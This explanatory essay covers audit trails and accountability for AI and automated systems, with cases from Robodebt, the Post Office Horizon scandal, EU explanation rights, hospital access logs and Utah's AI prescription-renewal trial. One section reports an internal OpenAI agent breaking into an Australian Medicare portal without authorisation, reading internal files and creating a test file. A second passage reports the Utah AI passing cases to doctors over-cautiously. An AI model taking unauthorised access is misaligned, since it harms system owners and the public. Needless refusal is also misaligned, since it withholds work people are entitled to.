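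The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used to decide on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Machinery now gets its AI requirements mainly through its own regulation. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the housing agency were in an EU country and never redesigned its agent, it would not have to comply until that 2030 deadline.

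Sharif's draft is unreliable on these points. It came out in August 2026, after the postponement, but gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act applies in full. It also wrongly places the six-month rule in Article 12, and its compliance checklist cites Article 12(4), which doesn't exist.

An organization can keep logs and still be unable to use them. According to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

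### The case against recording everything

A complete trail of the housing agent's work would be a file on every tenant it had checked, including those whose payments it never paused. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the common identifier that lets an auditor follow one request through several services also lets others follow a person through them. If the agency used the same reference number with the register, the tax office and the tenant's bank, anyone who could compare two of their logs could connect the tenant's dealings with those two bodies. Even a log of hashes alone can reveal that something happened and when. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain with an opaque code when a request leaves the organisation.

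Logs also collect secrets, because an agent's traffic can contain access tokens, as well as passwords that people paste into their prompts. AgentLoupe reads that traffic unencrypted to recognise prompts, so its records would be valuable to an attacker.

The argument from cost is mixed. Sharif estimates that a busy agent producing 10,000 records a day needs between 3.6 and 7.2 GB for a year's records, which is trivial. But those records contain hashes instead of documents. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, says that fuller logging produces enormous amounts of data. It also raises the bill for running the model, because the model has to write out its reasoning before each tool call. (How much that reasoning is worth as evidence is a separate matter.)

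Sharif proposes to solve the privacy problem by banning raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail and keeping only their hashes. Short, predictable content can be recovered from a hash, although Sharif's draft claims that no content can be. If the hashed input is just an address, someone can hash every address in the country and find the match, which takes an ordinary computer very little time. Mixing a random value into each hash prevents this, as long as the agency keeps the value secret.

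Erasing a record is also a problem because it breaks the chain. Sharif would replace the erased record with a marker that contains its original hash and tell validators to accept the break. The marker shows the deletion and the agency's stated reason, but an auditor can't tell whether that reason was genuine. Somebody could remove record 8911 and falsely cite a privacy request. Crosby and Wallach describe a stricter method, in which the parties agree in advance which kinds of event the operator may delete, and the operator can later prove that it deleted no others.

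The usual reply to these objections is to log different uses in different amounts. FINOS describes four tiers.

| Tier | What the organisation keeps | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security logs and a written reason for keeping so little | Low-stakes work that people check, such as code they review |
| 1 | Enough data, prompts and tool calls to reproduce what happened | Moderate stakes, development and testing |
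| 2 | The same, with the model's stated reasoning | Decisions that affect customers |
| 3 | Full context, with protection against tampering | High-risk payments, safety-critical systems |

FINOS says that tiers 0 and 1 aren't enough for the AI Act's stand-alone high-risk systems. That seems right for tier 0 but is less clear for tier 1, since Article 12 doesn't require logging a model's reasoning.

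A weakness of the scheme is that someone has to choose the tier before anyone knows which decision a tenant will dispute. Choosing the tier by action instead of by agent would help. The housing agent could leave a brief record when it reads the register and a full one when it asks to pause a payment, which is close to what Sharif requires for actions that change something outside the agent.

The agency can also keep documents and records for different lengths of time. It could store the tenant's documents separately under strict access rules, delete them once the appeal period ends, and keep only the hashes and the random values used to make them. The agency could not replay the decision from the hashes. But if the tenant had uploaded a new tenancy agreement before the pause and kept the file, the hash could still prove that the agency had received it.

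## Reasons, appeals and disputed records in government

If the tenant appeals, a tribunal can check record 8842 against the hash held by the outside witness and be fairly sure that nobody has altered it. The record cites version 12 of the pause rules, which the board approved on 3 March, but neither the rules nor the approval mentions a law. That is often enough for a company, which may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, but a public body needs a legal power for what it does to people, and the board couldn't create one by voting.

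### What an appeal body needs

Legislatures can give a machine the power to make official decisions. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Without such a provision, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a tax office letter that seemed to waive further interest on a debt. An official had typed a few details into a program that generated the letter. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter recorded no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one, and so it didn't bind the tax office.

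Public bodies must also often give reasons specific enough for the person to answer. Andrews describes a mother in Connecticut who was refused permission to move her disabled son into her rented home. The refusal came from a tenant-screening program that gave no reason. The reason turned out to be a shoplifting charge, since dropped, from years before the accident that left him unable to walk or talk. He spent an extra year in a nursing home. Even a brief reason such as "criminal charge found" would have given her something to dispute.

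An appeal body's powers determine what it needs from the audit trail. Some tribunals decide the case afresh, so they need to establish the facts, such as whether a tenant had really moved. A court reviewing the agency's conduct asks how the agency reached its decision.

| Question on appeal | What the trail must supply | What the housing agency has |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law allow the pause? | The legal provision behind the rule, and any advice on what it means | A rule number and a board minute |
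| Did the agency give the agent this job? | The wording of the approval | An approval, possibly only for flagging |
| Were the facts right? | The data as they stood, their source and known errors in it | Copies of the claim and the register entry |
| Did anyone consider this tenant's circumstances? | What the caseworker saw and could have done | A click at 8:40 |
| Could the tenant respond? | The notice, its date and any reply | Nothing before Friday's phone call |

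### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed on the first question. From 2015 to 2019, the department that paid benefits compared the earnings recipients had reported with the tax office's records. The law based each payment on a person's income in that fortnight, but the tax records often held only a yearly total. The department divided that total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's income in each one.

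Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. They earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Averaging therefore makes it look as if they hid $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The department could demand the money back unless the recipient found old payslips or bank statements to disprove this.

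Anyone could replay that calculation and get the same debt. But in November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case, the government conceded that averaging alone couldn't show that she owed anything. It later agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 debts, in a class action settlement that Andrews puts at about A$1.2 billion.

A royal commission reported in 2023 that departmental lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, and that the proposal put to Cabinet didn't mention this. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in several appeals that averages couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed his rulings nor stopped the scheme. The rulings were correct but helped only the few people who had appealed.

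Andrews argues that government systems should follow fixed rules, or at least be tested against them, because a machine-learning system may treat the same facts differently on different days. That would not have been enough for Robodebt, which followed a fixed rule. Andrews also asks whether an agency can trace each outcome to the legislation behind it, a test Robodebt would have failed. To pass that test, the housing agency would have to attach the legal provision, and any legal advice it had rejected, to version 12 of its rules.

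### Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, the problem was the records that prosecutors used to prove theft and false accounting, not the law, which was clear enough. The records came from Horizon, an ordinary accounting system with no AI. Fujitsu supplied and ran it, and the Post Office installed it in branches from 1999.

Sub-postmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran branches under contract. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt. The software had no option for disputing the figure, and a sub-postmaster who wanted to keep trading had to accept it. Anyone who then signed for cash that wasn't there could be charged with false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and some went to prison.

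Fujitsu had better evidence than the branch totals. It kept an audit store of the transactions that branches sent to its servers, and could extract the records of a single branch. Sub-postmasters had no direct access to this store. The Post Office could ask for extracts, but its contract covered only a limited number a year, and it had to pay for more.

The Post Office often prosecuted without asking for the audit data. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, it found nothing to suggest that anyone had obtained the audit data in her case. In the court's view, the Post Office had treated a shortfall on Horizon as a proven loss and left defendants to show that there hadn't been one.

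Seema Misra's trial in 2010 was unusual because the defence did challenge Horizon. Fujitsu extracted audit data for part of the disputed period, and one of its engineers gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when she went to prison. Around the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had put the accounts of dozens of branches out of balance. They considered correcting the figures remotely and recognised that this could lead to questions about tampering, according to a note of the discussion that Misra's lawyers didn't get to see.

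For years the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts. About 550 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, took it to the High Court. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He also found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was not robust. In that version, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if it came from the branch's counter. Similarly, an AI agent's actions look like a caseworker's when it uses the caseworker's login.

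The audit store couldn't show whether the sub-postmaster had entered a transaction, or whether a bug had corrupted it before it reached the store. A separate log of Fujitsu's remote access might have shown who entered it. But until 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful accounts recorded when users logged on and off, not what they did.

In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without requiring each person to appeal.

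English evidence law had made the problem harder to expose. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. That presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it.

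A defendant can rebut the presumption, but only with some evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault reports and audit data. If the housing agency took the tenant to court over an overpayment, the tenant would be in a similar position, because the agency would hold the error reports on its matching model. It seems fairer to make whoever relies on a disputed record disclose its known faults and say who could have changed it.

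### The right to an explanation in Europe

Someone refused a phone contract usually wants an explanation rather than the full audit records. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated credit assessment indicated that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting what the operator had been told.

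A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores from the six months before and after hers so she could check this information.

The Court of Justice took a different approach. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. Handing over a formula wouldn't satisfy this, and nor would describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. (A company could follow that suggestion and still give an explanation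 without recourse, if it described a change that left a second reason for refusal in place.)

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment therefore rules out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

This division makes sense because CK gets something she can read, and a regulator or court can get the records behind it. But the Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information, and the judgment doesn't adopt the expert's list of scores or offer another way to check. The explanation has to be true, but CK may need a regulator or judge to check that it is.

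This GDPR right is also aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing. The overnight pause fits that description at 2:14, but by 8:40 the agency could say that a person had decided. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it, so a caseworker's click might not take the pause outside the GDPR. The ruling in CK's case doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

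Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which people play a part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

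The article sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't mention access to logs or what would have changed the outcome. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure, allows exceptions in other laws, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited because it is overshadowed by the GDPR. That may be too pessimistic for public benefits, where a caseworker often makes the final decision. An agency that had to explain the AI system's role would have to say how much the caseworker's approval had added to the decision.

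It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026. Later amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpone the main rules on high-risk systems but do not change Article 86. However, the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A tenant could argue that the right exists now, but an agency would have a good argument that it doesn't yet apply.

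### US federal agencies

With an authorization to operate, a US agency accepts only a system's security and privacy risk, so it needs other rules for how AI affects the people it serves. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set these out in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

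Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and keep a suitable degree of human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, until April 2026, and required them to stop using any high-impact system that didn't. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. A December 2025 memorandum covered the neutrality and accuracy of language models that agencies buy, but did not address appeals.

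The memorandum that M-25-21 replaced had also required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. M-25-21 dropped this requirement, which weakens the right of appeal because people can hardly challenge the part AI played if they don't know about it. Similarly, in Britain, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

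American benefit claimants have an older and stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing before it cuts off their payments. The housing agency would have trouble meeting that standard however complete its audit trail was, because the tenant learned of the pause only when the rent did not arrive.

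### A breach with the evidence elsewhere

In the cases so far, an institution had chosen to use the system. In June 2026, however, an AI agent that no Australian official had approved got into a government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal is run by Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. OpenAI later explained that the server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, "without a private account or password".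 The agent had used this to read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. Because nobody had granted it access, there was no access decision to explain and no account that an access log could have recorded.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review covering billions of runs |
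| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness exists |

The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI's own records were good enough to find one breach among billions of runs, but they were of no use to Australia until the company decided to share them, 83 days after the event and about four weeks after its security team had written it up.

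OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similarly careful statement from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". How reassuring "no evidence" is depends on what the logs would have captured, and OpenAI was reporting on its own agent from its own logs. Services Australia could test for the weakness itself, but it would need the server's own records from June to check what the agent had done with it that month.

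The breach has led to several proposals about who should hold such evidence. In an October letter, a parliamentary committee urged the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI cyber risks. Under these recommendations, officials would consider reporting deadlines, but there is no set rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

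The committee's final report followed on 24 November. It contains more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The most relevant is number 22. As Neely (2026) paraphrases it in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task that they would otherwise be responsible for.

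This recommendation would usefully stop an organisation from blaming its agent. It wouldn't settle which organisation should be held responsible when a company builds an agent and a public body runs it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that British law leaves large developers far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. The recommendation also wouldn't produce any evidence. The Post Office was legally responsible for its own prosecutions, but sub-postmasters still needed a High Court case to establish who could change their accounts.

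Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but that fuller records become necessary once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. For a public body, giving advice may be the riskiest of these, because bad advice can stop someone from applying, which leaves no decision to appeal. If a benefits chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that students can't claim, and the tenant gives up, the agency has neither an application nor a refusal on file, and the chat log may be the only evidence of the mistake.

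*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) advises state and local agencies that build agents for non-experts, such as benefits chatbots. The guide comes from the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, and one of its four principles is to create an accessible audit trail. Because small teams may not manage everything at once, it advises them to start with what matters most for their agent's risks, write down what they haven't addressed and why, and plan how to close the gaps. For the chatbot, keeping a record of the conversation that the tenant can also access should be among the first priorities.

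## Access logs, clinical approval and clinicians' reliance in healthcare

A patient who requests a list of everyone who has opened their medical record may see many unfamiliar names. Most will belong to people involved in their care, such as the nurse who prepared the room or the radiologist who read the X-ray, but one could belong to a neighbour who works at the hospital and was curious. Hospitals have logged these accesses for many years, and they learned early that the logs record who opened a file but don't explain why.

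### Why "permitted" explains so little

The main US law on health privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its audit-control rule requires hospitals, insurers and others covered by the law to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information. A related provision requires them to review these records regularly. Neither provision specifies which fields a log must contain or requires a reason for each access. In 2011 the US health department proposed giving patients a report naming everyone who had opened their electronic records, but in 2018 it said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

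In the housing case, an auditor could trace a grant back to the rule that allowed it. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) point out in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that this is much less informative in a hospital. Medical students and junior doctors can change departments every week, so nobody can keep detailed access rules up to date, and a rule that wrongly shuts a doctor out can harm a patient. Hospitals therefore let many more people open a record than have reason to, and the same rule may permit both the surgeon and a curious neighbour.

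Staff could type a reason each time they open a record, but that would be a heavy burden on people who open dozens a day.

### A path from patient to employee

Fabbri and LeFevre's solution relies on the fact that the reason for an access is often already somewhere in the hospital's database. In their example, the log shows that Dr. Dave opened Alice's record. The software then:

1. starts from Alice's name in the log entry;
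2. finds Alice in the table of appointments;
3. reads which doctor the appointment was with;
4. checks that this is the employee in the log entry.

If Alice had an appointment with Dave, the employee who opened her record, there is a complete path from patient to employee, and the software can show her a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dave on 1/1/2010." An appointment with another doctor wouldn't be enough by itself, because the path wouldn't reach Dave. A longer path might explain the access, however. Bob's appointment was with Dr. Mike, but Mike and Dave both work in pediatrics, which could explain why Dave opened Bob's record.

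A template is the general form of a path, such as "the patient had an appointment with the employee". The software finds templates by building paths outward from the patient, one link at a time, and counting how many log entries each could explain. It drops any path that could explain less than 1% of the entries, since adding links can never raise that share. An administrator then reviews the remaining templates.

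Appointments usually name the doctor but not the nurse, so the software also infers which employees work together from the records they have both opened. A record that few people opened counts for more. If *n* employees opened a record, the link between each pair of them grows by 1/*n*². For example, if two employees opened a record that three people opened in total, their link grows by 1/9. If they also opened one that nobody else did, it grows by another 1/4, for a total of about 0.36. The software then sorts closely linked employees into groups. One of the groups it found was clearly the staff of a cancer center. Another was psychiatric care, including the medical students who were there that week.

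Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, during which 12,000 employees accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. They report that it can explain over 94% of accesses.

| What the software used | Accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses | 90% of all accesses |
| The same, with inferred working groups | Over 94% of all accesses on the test day |
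| Appointments, visits and documents only | 11% of first accesses |
| Longer paths, with groups and with lab, medication and radiology orders | 73% of first accesses on the test day |

Most of the log entries are employees reopening records, and the method treats the earlier access as an explanation for the later one. A snooper's second access to a record would therefore count as explained. The first might still go unexplained, so the figures for first accesses matter more.

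Fabbri and LeFevre also suggest using the method to find misuse by having investigators review only unexplained accesses. Even with 94% of accesses explained, about 270,000 a week would remain. Many of these would be innocent, since the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology and the nursing team that helps with IV lines across the hospital.

The researchers tested the method by adding an equal number of fake accesses, which paired employees and patients at random, rather than by using real snooping. In one of the broader versions, about a third of the accesses that the software explained were fake. Real snoopers may be harder to catch because they tend to look up people they know or have heard of, as hospital employees did with Britney Spears in 2008. If an employee who looked up a celebrity's record belonged to the same working group as the celebrity's doctor,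 the software would give an innocent explanation for the access.

### When an agent opens the record

An AI agent has no appointments, so something else has to connect it to the patient. If a doctor asks an agent to summarise Alice's history before a visit, the path can run from Alice to her appointment, to the doctor, and then through the delegation chain to the agent. If Alice herself asks for a prescription renewal, her request can replace the appointment in this path.

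Access is harder to explain when a hospital runs an agent every night over the records of all its diabetic patients. The path would go from Alice to the list of diabetic patients and from there to the nightly job. This explanation is true, but it is the same for every patient on the list, and it doesn't show why the agent read Alice's psychiatric notes as well as her blood sugar results. An agent can read an entire record in seconds, so the hospital needs to log the purpose of the task and which parts of the record the agent opened.

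Whatever replaces the appointment should also come from a system the agent can't write to. Otherwise, an agent that opened the wrong record could create a task that explains the access.

Agents could also make the explanations of human accesses less reliable. An agent that opens every record shares patients with every employee, so the method for finding working groups would treat it as a colleague of every employee. A hospital using this method would have to exclude such agents from the calculation, or "works with" could explain almost any access.

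### What a device clearance documents

The access log concerns who may see a record. Whether a hospital may use an AI system to diagnose or treat patients is a separate decision. In the US, much of the evidence for that decision is in the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA publishes its decision letter, the uses it has cleared, and usually a summary that describes the device, compares it with the older one and outlines the tests. Clearance is therefore based mainly on comparison, unlike a safety case. A reader can find out what the company compared its device with and how well it did on a set of test cases, but not how well it works on a particular hospital's patients or what clinicians do with its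 output.

Clearance applies to a particular version of a device, which is awkward for AI because companies often want to retrain their models. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

| Part of the plan | Invented example for software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays |
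|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the model on images from two new types of scanner |
| How the company will make and test them | Use 2,000 images that played no part in training, and release the update only if it finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs |
| Their likely benefits and risks | Fewer missed cases on the new scanners, but perhaps more false alarms on the old ones |

If the retrained model finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't use the plan to start flagging tumours, because that would be a new use. Such plans are one of the better answers to approvals going out of date, because the FDA agrees to the test before anyone knows the result. To explain why a hospital trusted a later version, an auditor would need the plan, the version number and the company's test results, which may never become public.

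Some software that advises health professionals needs no clearance under US law, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. This exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians will review that basis when they can, which should be tested. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption, saying it didn't intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

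The exemption doesn't cover software that deals directly with patients. But the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in a Utah trial in which AI renews prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A decision not to intervene isn't a clearance and provides no public summary of tests, so the evidence for trusting the Utah system is mostly in the state's own files.

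### Utah widens an AI's authority in stages

The trial began in January 2026. A patient proves their identity to an AI system made by Doctronic and photographs a pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, and can't start a new prescription or change a dose.

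The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) still has "draft" in its heading, but the parties signed it in October 2025. It widens the system's authority in three phases.

| Phase | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
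| From then on | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Other accounts give different thresholds. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Either account could be wrong, or could reflect a later change, since the office's director can amend the protocol in writing. To find out what authorized a particular renewal, an investigator would need the version of the protocol in force that day.

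More seriously, the agreement sets no pass marks for moving to the next phase, though it names the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. A later Utah trial with another company, Legion, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

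Even if the AI made no serious errors for 250 patients, its true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals.

### What Utah records

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report that includes how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often the AI agreed with doctors, any complaints, and a random sample of cases with personal details removed. It also promises to log "every decision point" and make the logs available for review, although the agreement doesn't specify who can review them.

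Patients get less information. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to create medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement waives this requirement for Doctronic's AI. Privacy law still applies, so patients may have other ways to get their data. They can also complain to the state, but they may find it hard to say what went wrong if they don't know what the AI recorded.

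The agreement also protects doctors who act "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deal with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who hadn't seen the case. Utah reduces this problem by requiring Doctronic to tell pharmacists that the renewal came from an AI, but anyone who later reads only the doctor's name could still be misled.

The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions but states that it is not "an endorsement or approval" of the AI. This leaves unclear how far the state vouches for the system's safety.

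### What 91% agreement means

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

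A second doctor reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the rate from 91%, because it excluded the renewals that the first doctor had accepted. Even 97% would be below the threshold Utah set for Legion, though the two trials cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

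At these rates, the AI would recommend renewing 720 of every 1,000 prescriptions requested. A first doctor would question about 65 of those renewals, and neither the first nor a second doctor would be satisfied with about 22. In the first phase, a doctor sees all 65 before the patient gets the drug. In the third phase, if the rates stayed the same, a 5–10% sample would include between three and six of the 65, and doctors would review them only after the prescriptions had gone out.

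Most of those 65 might do no harm. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". But Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and Fierce Healthcare notes the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The agreement page also reported that outside testers had found vulnerabilities that a hostile user might exploit.

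The reviewers also judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records show what a patient was given but may not reveal recent lab results, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy. If the AI doesn't ask the right question, the doctor may agree with its wrong decision because both lack the same information. The office nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their full records rather than requiring them to, partly because many Utah adults have no regular doctor. It also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with little information.

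### The critics and their power

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. In April it asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, arguing that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still checking every renewal.

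That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the third, in which no doctor reassesses most patients. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, also warns that vendors may change a system significantly after its adoption without the same scrutiny. A predetermined change control plan is meant to prevent this.

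The board can ask questions and pass judgement, but its role is only advisory, so it can't impose consequences. The power to cancel the trial lies with the office that set it up. The critics still had some effect. In the May memorandum, the office proposed removing the heart drug flecainide and adding checks for blood thinners. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a term under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The State of Utah's undated slides, *Healthcare AI*, list the removal of one drug and clearer liability terms among the trial's improvements, and include a request for the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

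The trial was still in its first phase after seven months. Utah has meanwhile approved trials with other companies. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems have signed on.

### Accepted, overridden or ignored

Doctors' agreement with Doctronic's AI is a form of reliance, unusual only because the state publishes it. Many hospitals keep similar logs of whether clinicians accepted a software warning or recommendation, overrode it (often choosing a reason from a menu) or did nothing.

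| What the log shows | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The clinician checked the advice, clicked without reading it, or had already decided to do the same thing |
| Overridden | The clinician had a good reason, or was tired of warnings |
| Ignored | The clinician never saw the advice, or read it and quietly changed the plan |

Override and acceptance rates for prescription warnings are hard to interpret on their own. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. When Nanji and colleagues (2014) had reviewers examine a sample of overrides at outpatient clinics, the reviewers judged about half to be appropriate. A high override rate may therefore mean that the clinicians are careless or that the warnings are poor, and a high acceptance rate is just as ambiguous.

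To measure how much the advice influenced a clinician, a hospital would have to record the clinician's decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. This takes time, so it is probably realistic only for a sample of cases. The hospital would also need to know whether the advice was right, and it may not find that out for weeks.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can avoid this last problem by using cases with known answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had been trained to use AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others, so their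 training clearly didn't protect them from the errors, though it may have helped.

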